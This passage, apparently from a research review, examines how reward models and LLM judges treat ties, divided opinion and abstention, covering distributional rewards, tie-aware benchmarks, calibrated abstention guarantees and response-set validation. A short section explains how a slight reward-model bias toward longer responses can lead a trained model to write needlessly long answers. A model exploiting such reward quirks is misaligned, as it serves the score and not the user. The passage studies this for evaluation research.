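Skywork gave the higher-scoring option in a pair nearly as high a probability for ties as for clear preferences. The figures slightly overstate the problem, because the higher of two probabilities is always at least 0.5, so small random errors alone raise the average above 0.5. The 0.58 in the middle column may therefore be fairly close to a real tie.

Much of the excess confidence seems to come from processing the labels before training. If three out of four people prefer A, training on their individual labels moves the margin towards 1.1, which corresponds to a 75% chance that A is preferred. A majority vote reduces those labels to a single win for A, and training on that win keeps widening the margin. Training on every label made the models less decisive about ties, but they still treated divided pairs much like agreed preferences. On HelpSteer2, a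 model that predicted scores directly from the combined labels gave the two responses an average gap of 1.57 on agreed preferences, 0.86 on agreed ties and 1.22 on divided pairs.

Zhang and colleagues' alternative predicts the mean and variance of a bell curve of possible rewards for each response, instead of a single number. The difference between two responses' rewards determines how likely each verdict is. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 means a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 in either direction means a slight preference, and anything larger means a significant one.

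This distinguishes pairs that have the same average margin but different levels of disagreement among labelers, which an ordinary reward model can't do. If the margin has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3, about 90% of labelers should call a tie. If the standard deviation is 2, only about 20% should, while 23% should significantly prefer A and 23% should significantly prefer B.

The researchers used AUROC to test whether the models could pick out divided pairs. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen divided pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen undivided one, so guessing gives 0.5.

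| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: AUROC | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority label | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| Mean and variance | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Mean and variance, older training method | 53.3% | 0.55 | 57.4% | 0.57 |
| Probability of each score from 1 to 5 | – | – | 65.9% | 0.65 |

The mean-and-variance model identified divided pairs better without becoming less accurate at predicting which response people preferred. Its AUROC was still only 0.62, so it ranks a divided pair and an undivided one in the wrong order 38% of the time. That might be good enough to select pairs for a second look, but not to determine which ones are divided.

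The older training method ignored ties and the difference between slight and significant preferences, and it did much worse. It also assumed that the rewards of two responses were independent, so ignoring ties can't explain the whole gap. Still, the result suggests that discarding ties and the strength of preferences makes it harder to train a model that reports doubt.

An explicit tie option doesn't solve the problem of divided opinion. Zhang and colleagues tested an LLM judge on MultiPref pairs using the prompt from the Arena-Hard benchmark, which allows ties. The judge named a winner on 73% of pairs where annotators agreed on a preference and 43% of pairs where they agreed on a tie, so it recognised many ties. But it also named a winner on 74% of pairs where annotators disagreed.

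They also used the last model in the table to look for divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that uses an LLM judge to compare chatbots. Of the 50 prompts the model rated most divisive, 21 had one response that complied and another that refused, and 8 were too vague to have one clear interpretation. WildBench's judge preferred the response that complied in all 21 cases. A chatbot asked for clarification in 6 of the vague cases and lost 5 times. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing such prompts from tests of general ability, because a developer might reasonably prefer a chatbot that refuses or asks.

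### When a model trains against a score that always decides

A slight preference in a reward model can have a large effect when a language model is trained against it. The standard method applies a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the starting model. Ideally, training then multiplies the original odds between two responses by exp(margin/β), a result Liu and colleagues also use. A probability of 0.66, the average for agreed ties in the first column above, corresponds to a margin of about 0.66. With β = 0.1, a model that was equally likely to give either response should end up favouring one by about 760 to 1.

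Real training stops well short of this ideal, and the reward model's random preferences on different prompts may partly cancel out. But if it consistently has a slight preference for the longer of two equally good responses, the effect won't cancel out, and the language model will learn to write long responses even for users who want a quick opinion.

The training algorithm can magnify small differences further. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each response's score, then normally divides the result by the spread of scores in the group. Eight responses with scores between 2.00 and 2.01 then affect training as much as eight with the same pattern of scores between 0 and 10, even if the small differences are noise.

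A reward that allows exact ties avoids this. The method in *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) first checks which responses have the right final answer, then asks a judge to sort those into ranked tiers. Each response earns one point for every response in a lower tier and half a point for every other response in its own tier, and this total is divided by the number of comparisons. If A is on top, B and C tie, and D is last, they score 1, ½, ½ and 0. The method then subtracts the average, which leaves ½, 0, 0 and −½. If every response ties, they all get zero, and this part of the reward doesn't push the model in any direction.

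A reward model that outputs a variance with each reward could serve a similar purpose. The developer could ignore margins that are small compared with the variance, or subtract a penalty for responses that divide people. However, the penalty would favour bland responses over ones that some users love and others dislike. Zhang and colleagues suggest removing divided cases or handling them separately during training, but they didn't train a language model with their distributional rewards, so the idea that this would lead to better responses is still untested.

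Variance learned from disagreement can also show only that people are split on responses like those in the training data, not that a response is unlike anything in the data. A language model produces more unfamiliar responses as it trains, and the predicted variance for them may be as unreliable as the predicted mean. Training several reward models and checking where they disagree, as Lee and colleagues did to choose questions, is a better way to detect these responses.

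### Ties in reward-model benchmarks

Most benchmarks measure only whether a reward model scores the better response higher, so they don't penalize a model that is far too confident about ties. *RewardBench 2* (2025) includes a separate set of questions with several correct answers. Part of the score depends on whether the model ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one. The rest depends on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the highest and lowest correct ones.

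Suppose the question asks for a prime number below 20. A reward model gives 5 points to "2", 4.5 to "7", 1 to "13" and 0 to "9". It ranks all the primes above the wrong answer, but the primes differ by up to 4 points, while "13" is only one point above "9". A language model trained on these rewards would learn to avoid "13" more strongly than to prefer it to "9". The second part of the score penalises this imbalance.

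The test covers ties between equally correct answers, the easiest kind of tie to define. A model could pass it and still be far too confident about the necklace pair, which has no answer key.

Other benchmarks count ties against a model. *IdeaReward* (2026) compares ways of scoring research ideas and treats a lower tie rate as better. Its own reward models gave two ideas the same score about 1% of the time or less, while LLM judges restricted to whole numbers often did so in more than 40–60% of cases. Coarse scores hide real differences, but a low tie rate doesn't show that a model can tell better ideas from worse ones. A model that scores to several decimal places will almost never produce an exact tie, even between two ideas of equal merit.

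Scoring ties differently can also change which model appears best. *IsoVRBench* (2026) tests reward models for video and reports accuracy both without ties and with ties counted as wrong. One model, VisionReward, expressed no preference on 21% of pairs. It ranked second of nine when those pairs were excluded and seventh when they were counted as errors. PickScore, which never tied, rose from fifth to second. If each tie earned half a point, as a coin toss would on average, VisionReward would rank about sixth. Much of its high accuracy without ties therefore seems to come from skipping difficult pairs.

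### Comparing the two forms directly

None of these experiments directly compares forced choice with abstention. B-Pref's teachers are simulated, an automatic metric or a model supplied the ties in the DPO experiments, and the labelers in *Diverging Preferences* all had some way to mark two responses as equal. The results show what happens when a developer processes uncertain pairs in different ways, but not how the labels would differ if people had to choose.

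A direct test would give the same pairs to two randomly chosen groups of labelers. One group would have to choose A or B, while the other could also answer "tie" or "can't tell". Researchers would then train identical reward models on the two sets of labels. Both groups should work the same number of paid hours, because a labeler who can decline may get through more pairs.

The choice of test pairs matters just as much. Testing the models only on pairs that the second group decided would leave out the cases where forced guesses might help. A third group of labelers, large enough to show how opinion splits on each pair, would provide a fairer standard. Researchers should also train a language model against each reward model and have people compare the responses, since Chittepu and colleagues found that the model that predicts preferences best doesn't necessarily write the best responses.

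A cheaper version could start from MultiPref, whose labelers already marked ties and slight preferences. Researchers could discard the ties, label them 50–50, model them as ties, or ask new labelers to choose a side on just those pairs. The new labels would also show how often labelers agree when forced to choose on ties, and whether they tend to choose the longer response.

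## How can an LLM judge decide when to abstain?

A developer who wants an LLM judge to abstain can add an answer such as "cannot assess" and let the judge decide when to use it. The developer can instead require a verdict on every case, measure the judge's confidence in each verdict, and withhold those with confidence below a threshold, which excludes a different set of cases.

### How often judges decline

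Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had several judges rate essays, dialogues and chatbot replies against written criteria. One judge was Jev, which returns a probability for each option instead of text. On criteria with three to five levels, Jev's last option was "Cannot assess / not applicable", which it chose for 28 of 3,414 ratings (0.8%).

Seventeen of the 28 ratings Jev declined to give were for one criterion, error recovery in a dialogue, which it had to rate for only 25 dialogues. A judge presumably has nothing to rate when a dialogue contains no errors, and some of the human raters also answered "N/A" on this criterion. On all other criteria combined, Jev declined about once in 300 ratings.

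Yet Jev was often wrong. It matched the human raters' average, rounded to the nearest level, on 13% to 69% of the ratings, depending on the dataset. Being unsure between a 3 and a 4 is no reason to answer "not applicable", so Jev may have used the option as intended. If so, the option handles criteria that don't fit the case but does little about uncertainty over which score to give. Jev rated error recovery on only eight dialogues, too few to show whether it declined to rate the right ones.

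Instructions can also discourage abstention. In the same study, the LLM judges were told to abstain only when the material was inaccessible, garbled or impossible to judge on the question, and not when they had some evidence. For yes/no criteria, the description of the abstention option ended with "use rarely".

In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) tested judges on claims that a benchmark labels as neither supported nor refuted. The judges read each claim along with evidence that human annotators had collected, and answered "supports", "refutes", "conflicting" or "not enough evidence". Four recent models answered "supports" or "refutes" 21% to 48% of the time on 150 claims labelled conflicting, and 9% to 29% of the time on 35 claims labelled as lacking evidence. Only "not enough evidence" is an abstention, because "conflicting" is a judgment about the evidence, much as a tie is a judgment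 about two responses.

They did so even though the prompt explained when to answer "conflicting", told them not to reduce a mixed case to "refutes", and gave three worked examples. When Xu cut all this and left only a short definition of each label, the judges took a side on 59% to 64% of the conflicting claims. With the detailed prompt, they also gave fewer false "conflicting" answers on one-sided claims, so it didn't simply make them choose that label more often regardless of the evidence. A developer who adds an option to abstain can therefore make it much more useful by defining it carefully.

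The models could often identify the conflict when asked directly. In a fresh conversation, Xu asked them only whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation. GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes and quoted both sides for 29 of the 44 conflicting claims on which it had taken a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 28 of 45. The other two models failed a check on how reliably they answered this question. Having the judge list the evidence on each side before its verdict helped only partly. GPT-5.6 Terra then took a side on 17 fewer conflicting claims, but it also called 11 more one-sided claims conflicting.

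A confidence threshold would have missed most of these cases. In a test, a panel of three older models took a side on 28 claims with conflicting evidence. Its average confidence on them was 0.90, compared with 0.93 for its correct verdicts on claims with one-sided evidence, and its confidence was at least 0.85 on 24 of the 28. In one case, the evidence was that face masks don't cause a lack of oxygen in healthy people, with a qualification about lung patients who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The panel answered "refutes" with a confidence of 0.96.

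The labels behind these figures are not very reliable. When two people reviewed 20 of the claims, one picked three as conflicting and the other picked two, with no overlap. The rates therefore measure how often judges disagree with the benchmark's labels, which may differ from how often they are wrong.

### Where confidence comes from

The measure of confidence that needs the least computation is the probability a model assigns to the word it writes as its verdict. If "True" has a probability of 0.9 and "False" 0.1, the verdict is "True" and the confidence is 0.9. Comparing only these two probabilities forces a choice, even on a case where the judge would otherwise have answered "cannot assess".

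The verdict's probability can fail as a measure of confidence if the judge explains itself first. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, the judge states its decision before its reasons, and the probabilities vary enough to be useful. Xu had gpt-oss-120b write its reasoning before its verdict. Across 279 responses, the probability of the chosen verdict never fell below 0.9999. On the 57 conflicting claims where the model took a side, "conflicting" was not among the 20 most likely continuations. The reasoning had already determined the verdict. Xu also tried making the model answer with a single letter, but the other three letters had probabilities below one in ten billion. Developers should check that the probabilities vary before setting a threshold on them.

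A judge can also state its confidence as a number, or answer the same question several times and use the share of matching verdicts as its confidence. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) compared several measures on pairs of responses that people had already judged. Sampling several chains of reasoning did about as well as the simpler measures but took more computation.

"Trust or Escalate" proposes a different kind of repetition, called simulated annotators. Each simulated annotator is the same model with a different prompt, which contains a few example pairs and one real labeler's preferences between them. If five simulated annotators give response A probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, the verdict is A, and the confidence is the average of those probabilities, 0.75.

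The table shows results for GPT-4-turbo, a long-superseded model, judging pairs of chatbot responses. AUROC measures how well the model's confidence separates verdicts people agreed with from the rest, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing.

| Measure of confidence | Average gap between confidence and agreement | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the verdict | 21.7 points | 0.64 |
| Stated confidence | 21.5 points | 0.55 |
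| Simulated annotators, random preferences | 11.3 points | 0.71 |
| Simulated annotators, real preferences | 9.5 points | 0.72 |

The model's stated confidence was almost useless for finding its errors. Simulated annotators did much better, but mostly not because they imitated real people. Examples with random preferences achieved 85% of the reduction in the gap. Most of the benefit seems to come from varying the prompt and averaging the answers, which developers can do without records of individual labelers. On a second dataset, of summaries, real preferences accounted for most of the small improvement in ranking.

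The order of the responses can also distort a judge's confidence. *SCOPE*, a 2026 method from the same team as *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, has the judge compare each pair twice, in opposite orders, and combines the answers. If a judge gives A a 90% chance of being the better response when A comes first but only 40% when it comes second, the average is 65%, which is much less certain than the first answer.

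Agreement between different models is a weaker signal than it looks, because models share many of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, express this as an effective number of independent judges. If n judges make errors with an average correlation of ρ, the effective number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The errors of ten judges built from five small open models had a correlation of 0.21, so the ten counted as about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading commercial models from different companies were right much more often, 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they counted as only 1.4 independent judges. A unanimous verdict from all three is therefore not much better evidence than a verdict from one.

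### From a score to a guarantee

A threshold of 0.9 on any of these scores doesn't ensure 90% agreement with people. When Jung and colleagues applied it to GPT-4-turbo's verdicts on summaries, agreement reached 90% in only 42% of repeated tests. In their own method, the developer chooses a tolerated rate of disagreement, α, and a tolerated risk of exceeding it, δ. The method then guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the verdicts the system gives will agree with people at least 1 − α of the time.

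1. Collect a calibration set of cases that people have judged (500 pairs in most of the experiments), and record the judge's verdict and confidence on each. If several people judged a pair, the majority's choice counts.
2. Start with a very strict threshold. Count the verdicts that pass it and how many of those disagree with people.
3. Calculate an upper bound on the true rate of disagreement. At this rate, the chance of seeing so few disagreements would be exactly δ.
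4. If the bound is no higher than α, lower the threshold slightly and repeat. Stop at the first failure and keep the last threshold that passed.

Suppose α and δ are both 0.1, and 200 verdicts clear the current threshold. If 14 of them disagree with people, the observed rate is 7% and the upper bound is just under 10%, so the threshold passes. One more disagreement would push the bound above 10%. Even with no disagreements, at least 22 verdicts must clear a threshold before this test can certify 90% agreement.

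The safety margin makes the method more reliable. Jung and colleagues also tried omitting it and choosing the loosest threshold at which the observed disagreement was no more than 10%. With GPT-4-turbo, this met the 90% target in 47.5% of repeated tests, while their method met it in 90.8%. Coverage was nearly the same, at 57.7% without the margin and 55.7% with it.

The method can also chain several judges, each with its own confidence threshold. In the main experiments, Mistral-7B judged every pair first. If its confidence was too low, the pair went to GPT-3.5-turbo, which cost more, and if that model's confidence was also too low, the pair went to GPT-4-turbo. The system abstained if GPT-4-turbo's confidence was below its threshold as well.

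When GPT-4-turbo had to decide every pair from Chatbot Arena, it agreed with people on about 78% of them. The table shows the results for the chain.

| Target agreement | Agreement achieved | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75.2% | 99.9% |
| 80% | 81.7% | 79.1% |
| 85% | 86.2% | 63.2% |
| 90% | 90.8% | 48.1% |

Above 75%, each five-point increase in guaranteed agreement reduced coverage by 15 to 21 points. On another dataset, where people could also call a tie, GPT-4-turbo agreed with them only 63% of the time, and an 80% guarantee left 57% of the pairs undecided.

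The two cheaper judges made 88% of the decisions at the 80% target, but whether the chain saves money depends on how many annotators it simulates. With five per judge and a target of 85%, it cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4-turbo once about every pair. With one per judge, it cost 0.66 times as much and covered 60.9% of the pairs, 2.3 points fewer than with five. At a target of 80%, the one-annotator version cost about a fifth as much as GPT-4-turbo alone and covered 77.6%. These costs exclude the people needed to judge the remaining pairs, who would have about 224,000 left to settle out of a million at that coverage.

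The pairs on which the system abstained were also harder for people. *Trust or Escalate* reports three to five extra human judgments per pair, and on average 81.5% of them matched the majority when the system had abstained, compared with 90.2% when it had decided. Random answers from groups of this size would score about 69–75%, so people were fairly divided on many of the abstained pairs. But they weren't evenly split on all of them, and some abstentions must reflect the LLM judges' own limits.

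Several other tools build on the same idea. *Risk Control for LLM as a Judge with Abstention*, a worked example from the MAPIE software library, uses simulated data to set two thresholds for a judge that looks for invented facts. One threshold is for clearing an answer and the other is for flagging it, much like the thresholds described earlier for cases where one kind of error is worse than another.

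*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) describes a method for cases with more than two candidate responses. The judge first produces a shortlist that, with high probability, contains the response people prefer. It then names a single winner only if it can certify the choice, and otherwise abstains or passes the case on. If the shortlist has narrowed ten responses to two, whoever takes over has much less to read. Unlike a *response set*, the shortlist reflects the judge's uncertainty about which single response people prefer, and doesn't imply that several responses are reasonable.

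### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same source as the calibration set. Jung and colleagues examined one departure from this assumption by calibrating on responses from some chatbots and testing on responses from others. The system still met its targets in more than 90% of repeated tests, but coverage fell from 48.1% to 31.8% at the 90% target. The test was fairly mild, though, because all the pairs came from the same platform. A threshold calibrated on casual chat might fail badly on medical questions. It might also fail when a developer trains a language model against the judge, because the responses will drift from those in the calibration set.

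The same model can also give different verdicts depending on where it is hosted. Xu ran gpt-oss-120b through two hosting services with the same prompt and claims, and the verdicts differed on 22% of the claims. A developer who switches hosts should therefore recalibrate the threshold.

The promised rate is also an average over all the verdicts the system gives. Suppose 90% of these concern everyday questions, with 93% agreement, and the other 10% concern legal questions, with 63% agreement. The overall rate is 90%, so the guarantee holds, but a lawyer who relied on it would overestimate agreement on legal questions. For the guarantee to hold on legal questions too, the developer needs a separate calibration set for them.

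The guarantee also covers only agreement with people, so a judge that shares the labelers' biases can still pass the test.

Passing a case to a stronger judge only helps if that judge is right where the cheaper one is wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 84 most confident errors on criteria with several levels and checked how three LLM judges had rated the same cases. In 242 of 252 ratings, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer as Jev. If their errors had been independent of Jev's, about half would have matched. Using Jev first and passing its doubtful cases to an LLM judge was often much cheaper than using the LLM judge alone. But when the researchers chose the threshold on separate data, this approach never beat the best single judge by more than 1.5 percentage points.

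The guarantee holds despite shared errors, because these errors also occur in the calibration set and make the thresholds stricter. But they limit how much coverage a stronger judge can add.

### Searching before abstaining

A judge that is unsure because it lacks evidence can look for some before it abstains. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, the judge checks answers to factual questions. If it is unsure, it gets a second prompt that includes the top three web results for the question. Each attempt has its own confidence threshold.

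The table shows coverage when the researchers allowed at most 20% of the verdicts to be wrong. Qwen3-8B both answered the questions and acted as the judge.

| Question set | Without search | With search | With search, strict guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% | 93% |
| PopQA | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| NQ-Open | 7% | 82% | 5% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% | 30% |

On PopQA, search raised the judge's accuracy from 44% to 88%. Its 12% error rate was then below the 20% limit, so the judge no longer had to abstain.

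The last two columns differ because the researchers tried every combination of the two thresholds on the calibration data and kept the one with the highest coverage. With so many combinations, some will look safe by luck. The last column corrects for this, and the promised guarantee strictly holds only there. The researchers argue that the correction is far too cautious, because neighbouring thresholds accept almost the same cases. In their tests, the average error rate stayed within the limit for every judge and question set even without the correction. A developer who only needs good average performance can probably rely on the uncorrected thresholds, but one who has promised a client a maximum error rate can't.

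The evidence also seems to account for only part of the gain, although the researchers credit it with the improvement. In a control that used the second prompt but left the space for search results empty, coverage still rose from 5% to 57% on HotpotQA and from 59% to 83% on TriviaQA. The evidence therefore accounts for only about a quarter of the gain on HotpotQA and two fifths on TriviaQA. One possible explanation for the rise without evidence is that a judge that sees no support for an answer is more likely to call it wrong, and that many of Qwen3-8B's answers really were wrong.

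With errors limited to 5%, the same judge covered 12% of TriviaQA and almost none of the other datasets, even with search and without the correction. A better measure of confidence can increase coverage at low error limits. At a limit of 10%, the judge covered 4% of HotpotQA when the researchers used the probability of the verdict, and 44% when they trained an add-on to the model to predict whether its verdicts were right. The error rate stayed within the limit either way. A poor measure of confidence mainly reduces coverage, since the calibration adjusts for it.

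Search results change over time, so the researchers repeated the searches about three months later. Many of the pages were different, but with the old thresholds the error rate stayed within the limit and coverage changed by no more than six percentage points.

Searching made the judge less confident on 14–29% of the questions, depending on the question set. It is also the wrong response to Xu's conflicting claims, because the judge already had the evidence for both sides.

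### What a bare forced choice misses

Developers also use LLMs to check benchmark labels, often by making them choose an answer and comparing it with the intended one. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, tested this on minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, only one of which is meant to be acceptable. About 20 people had judged each of 348 English pairs, and 12 had judged each of 1,693 Quebec French pairs. They all had to pick a sentence. On 19 of the English pairs and 112 of the French ones, at most half picked the intended sentence. For example, people split evenly between "James is pleasant to flee from" and "James is apt to flee from".

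Three LLMs then checked the same pairs. In one version they had to choose a sentence, and the researchers flagged a pair as disputed if an LLM chose the unintended one. In the other version the LLMs rated each sentence separately from 1 to 5, and the researchers flagged a pair unless the intended sentence scored higher. The table compares the LLMs with people on the English pairs, using the remaining people's judgments as the standard.

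| Who checked the labels | Disputed pairs caught | Flagged pairs that were disputed | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 47% | 16% | 87% |
| Majority of five people | 44% | 32% | 93% |
| LLMs, forced choice | 9–20% | 21–36% | 94–95% |
| LLMs, separate ratings | 38–52% | 9–19% | 81–90% |

Under forced choice, the LLMs agreed with the majority more often than five people did, yet missed at least four fifths of the disputed pairs. This agreement means little, because always picking the intended sentence would match the majority on roughly 95% of the pairs and catch none of the disputed ones. On the French pairs, the LLMs caught more of the disputes under forced choice (38–46%), but still fewer than a single person did.

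Rating the sentences separately identified more of the disputed pairs, but it also wrongly flagged many more undisputed ones. Some of these errors probably come from the coarse scale, since a pair counts as disputed whenever its two sentences get the same rating.

Forced choice can still reveal disputes. The people in this study also had to choose, but many of them judged each pair, so their split answers showed which pairs were disputed. The three LLMs rarely split on the same pairs as people did, and Tang and Qu caught only 11% of the disputed English pairs by taking a majority vote among the LLMs. None of the LLMs could answer "can't tell", so the study doesn't show whether an option to abstain or a confidence threshold would have caught more.

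The errors also affected the benchmark. Tang and Qu tested ten open language models on pairs whose labels people supported. The models scored 18.9 percentage points lower on the pairs that Gemini 3.8 Flash had flagged through its ratings than on the pairs it had accepted. Removing every flagged pair therefore raised the models' scores, by 5.6 points more than removing the same number at random. This barely changed the ranking of the ten models, but it made them look better at grammar than they were. A repeat in Dutch, with the methods fixed in advance, found a gap of 13.4 points between accepted and flagged pairs.

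## How should judges be scored when a case has no single right answer?

Before relying on an LLM judge, a developer usually compares its verdicts with human ratings on a sample of cases. Several people rate each case, and each has to pick one answer. The developer then reduces the ratings to one label per case, often by majority vote, and counts how often the judge gives the same label.

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) is a typical recent example, with five annotators. It reports the judge's raw agreement with the combined label and also Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

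κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often the judge and the people would match if each gave answers at their usual rates without looking at the cases. Suppose both call half of all comments toxic and they agree on 90% of comments. Chance agreement is 50%, so κ is 0.8. If both call only a tenth of comments toxic, chance agreement is 82%, and the same 90% agreement gives a κ of only 0.44.

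Neither percent agreement nor kappa has an obvious pass mark, so researchers compare a judge's score with how well people agree with each other. With five annotators, for example, they can calculate kappa for each of the ten pairs and count the judge as reliable if its kappa is comparable. LLM judges often score well on these measures. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found that judges agreed with experts on 66% to 96% of cases in 13 studies, with a median of 83%, and that kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 in ten studies.

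### What a forced rating leaves out

This procedure assumes that every case has one right label. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) examine what happens when some cases don't. For example, a rater may be unable to tell whether a comment is an insult or a joke between friends. Guerdan and colleagues propose having raters tick every answer they find reasonable (their "response set") instead of choosing one.

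In one account, people's forced ratings differ for three reasons: they read the case or the criterion differently, they make mistakes, and they choose differently when more than one answer seems reasonable to them. A developer can learn what people think of the case only from the differences in reading.

Suppose 100 people rate a comment. Twenty find only "toxic" reasonable, 30 find only "not toxic" reasonable, and 50 find both reasonable. If everyone must choose one label, the result depends on which label those 50 choose.

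| When both answers seem reasonable, people say "toxic" | Forced "toxic" rate | Majority label | Find "toxic" reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the time | 30% | Not toxic | 70% |
| Four fifths of the time | 60% | Toxic | 70% |

Raters' opinions of the comment are the same in both rows, but the majority label changes. A guideline such as "when in doubt, flag it" could be enough to move a group of raters from one row to the other.

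Mistakes also change the result. If ten of the 50 people overlook the harmless reading, they will treat "toxic" as the only reasonable answer, and the forced rate in the first row will rise from 30% to 38%.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, expresses this as a product:

forced rates = F × E × θ.

θ lists the shares of people with each response set (20%, 30% and 50% in the example). E contains the chances that someone reports a different set by mistake, and F contains the chances of picking each answer from a given set. The model uses the same E and F for all raters, which is a simplification, since some people are surely more careful or quicker to flag a comment than others.

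Forced ratings reveal only the product, so a developer can't work out θ from them. If 30% of ratings are "toxic", 30 of 100 raters might find only "toxic" reasonable and the other 70 only "not toxic", or all 100 might find both reasonable and choose "toxic" 30% of the time. The share who find "toxic" reasonable could therefore be anywhere from 30% to 100%. Guerdan and colleagues prove that infinitely many values of θ fit the same forced ratings whenever there are more possible response sets than buttons. Hiring more raters only makes the estimate of that 30% more precise. Keeping the full 30–70 split instead of the majority label doesn't help either, because the split has already passed through F.

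Agreement between people, the usual benchmark, has the same flaw. In the first row of the table, two randomly chosen people give different forced answers 42% of the time, but only 12% of pairs hold incompatible views, where one person accepts only "toxic" and the other only "not toxic". Most of the apparent disagreement comes from forcing people to pick one answer, and this inflated disagreement lowers the standard that an LLM judge has to meet.

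### How the wrong judge can win

Two imaginary LLM judges show how this affects a developer's choice of judge. The developer runs each judge many times on the comment above, with both a forced-choice prompt and a response-set prompt, and compares it with the people in the first row, who say "toxic" a fifth of the time when both answers seem reasonable. Judge X's response sets exactly match the people's, but when its response set contains both answers, its forced choice is "toxic" four fifths of the time. Judge Y's response sets never contain both answers.

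| | Forced "toxic" rate | Accept "toxic" | Accept "not toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 70% | 80% |
| Judge X | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Judge Y | 30% | 30% | 70% |

Any measure based on forced ratings would score Judge Y as perfect on this comment and Judge X as wrong, even though Judge X exactly estimates the share of people who could reasonably call the comment toxic and Judge Y greatly underestimates it.

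The measure Guerdan and colleagues prefer compares the last two columns instead. It squares the difference between the share of people and the share of the judge's runs that accept each answer, then adds up the squares. Lower scores are better. Judge X scores 0 and Judge Y scores 0.4² + 0.1², or 0.17. Averaging these scores over all cases gives the judge's mean squared error.

In the final version of their experiments, Guerdan and colleagues compared nine commercial LLMs on 11 rating tasks from existing datasets, in which people had rated text for properties such as toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. For each task, they picked the best judge by each measure of agreement, then tested it on two jobs. One was filtering, where the judge should suppress the same texts as people would. The other was estimating how common a property is, such as the share of a chatbot's responses that are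 toxic.

Both jobs require the developer to choose an appropriate threshold. At a threshold of 50%, a text counts as toxic if at least half of the raters include "toxic" in their response sets. The comment above would count as toxic at 50% but not at 80%.

Judges selected by the standard forced-choice measures performed up to 31% worse than judges selected by response sets. In one example from the guide to the researchers' code, the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, ranked fourth under forced choice.

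The earlier version, which tested eight LLMs, shows why the rankings change. The researchers ran each LLM ten times per case with each kind of prompt, and estimated how often a judge that had picked the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. For the fluency of summaries, the estimates ranged from 10% to 53% across the LLMs. On that task, choosing a judge by one forced-choice measure meant picking GPT-3.5 Turbo over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries 28 percentage points larger. On another task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, choosing by Cohen's kappa gave the best judge for estimating how common the property was. The harm from forced-choice scoring therefore varies a lot between tasks, and 31% is the worst case.

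An important limitation of these results is that the datasets contained only forced ratings, so the raters' response sets are unknown. The researchers assumed that, within each task, a fixed share of the people who picked the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. They repeated the analysis for different shares, within the range they had measured in LLMs. The experiments therefore show how badly forced choice could mislead a developer if people resemble LLMs in this respect, but not how often it does so.

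The comparison also favours response sets by design, because the researchers defined success at both jobs in terms of response sets. But if a platform's policy is to remove a comment when most people call it toxic in a yes/no vote, forced votes are the right standard and Judge Y is the right choice. The argument for response sets is strongest when a developer wants to know whether a substantial number of people could reasonably object to a text, as in many safety evaluations.

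### Collecting response sets, or doing without them

Guerdan and colleagues first recommend giving raters a button for every response set. For a yes/no question, this means adding "maybe" and telling raters to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable. Two answers allow only three response sets, but three answers allow seven and a five-point scale allows 31, so longer scales need tick boxes.

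One suggestion for comparisons between two responses is a "tie" button. This works only if the instructions define a tie as a case where either response could reasonably be called better. If a tie means that the responses are equally good, as it usually does, the labeler torn between the two necklace answers still couldn't honestly choose it.

A developer who already has forced ratings can collect a small number of response sets and use them to correct the rest. In the first row of the toxicity example, 70 people answered "not toxic", and 40 of them also found "toxic" reasonable. The correction therefore adds 40/70 of the "not toxic" answers to the 30% who answered "toxic", giving the true figure of 70%. In the experiments, 100 ratings made in both formats were enough to estimate this fraction and select judges that performed almost as well as those selected with complete response sets.

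The correction succeeded partly because the simulated people followed one fixed fraction for every case in a task, as the correction assumes. Real people will accept "toxic" much more readily for a borderline comment than for a recipe. If a developer applied the fraction 40/70 to a recipe that nobody had called toxic, the correction would imply that 57% of people found "toxic" reasonable. A developer could reduce this problem by estimating separate fractions for texts that few, some and many people call toxic, though this would take more than 100 ratings.

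If collecting response sets is impossible, the researchers recommend comparing the full distributions of forced answers instead of majority labels. The earlier version favours one form of the KL divergence, which heavily penalizes a judge for almost never giving an answer that people often give. Judges selected with this measure were nearly as good as those selected with response sets when at most about 20–30% of the people who picked the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. The guide to the code instead recommends a related measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which suggests that the best choice depends on the models and tasks. The guide also suggests repeating the analysis under different assumptions about people's response sets to check whether the same judge still ranks first.

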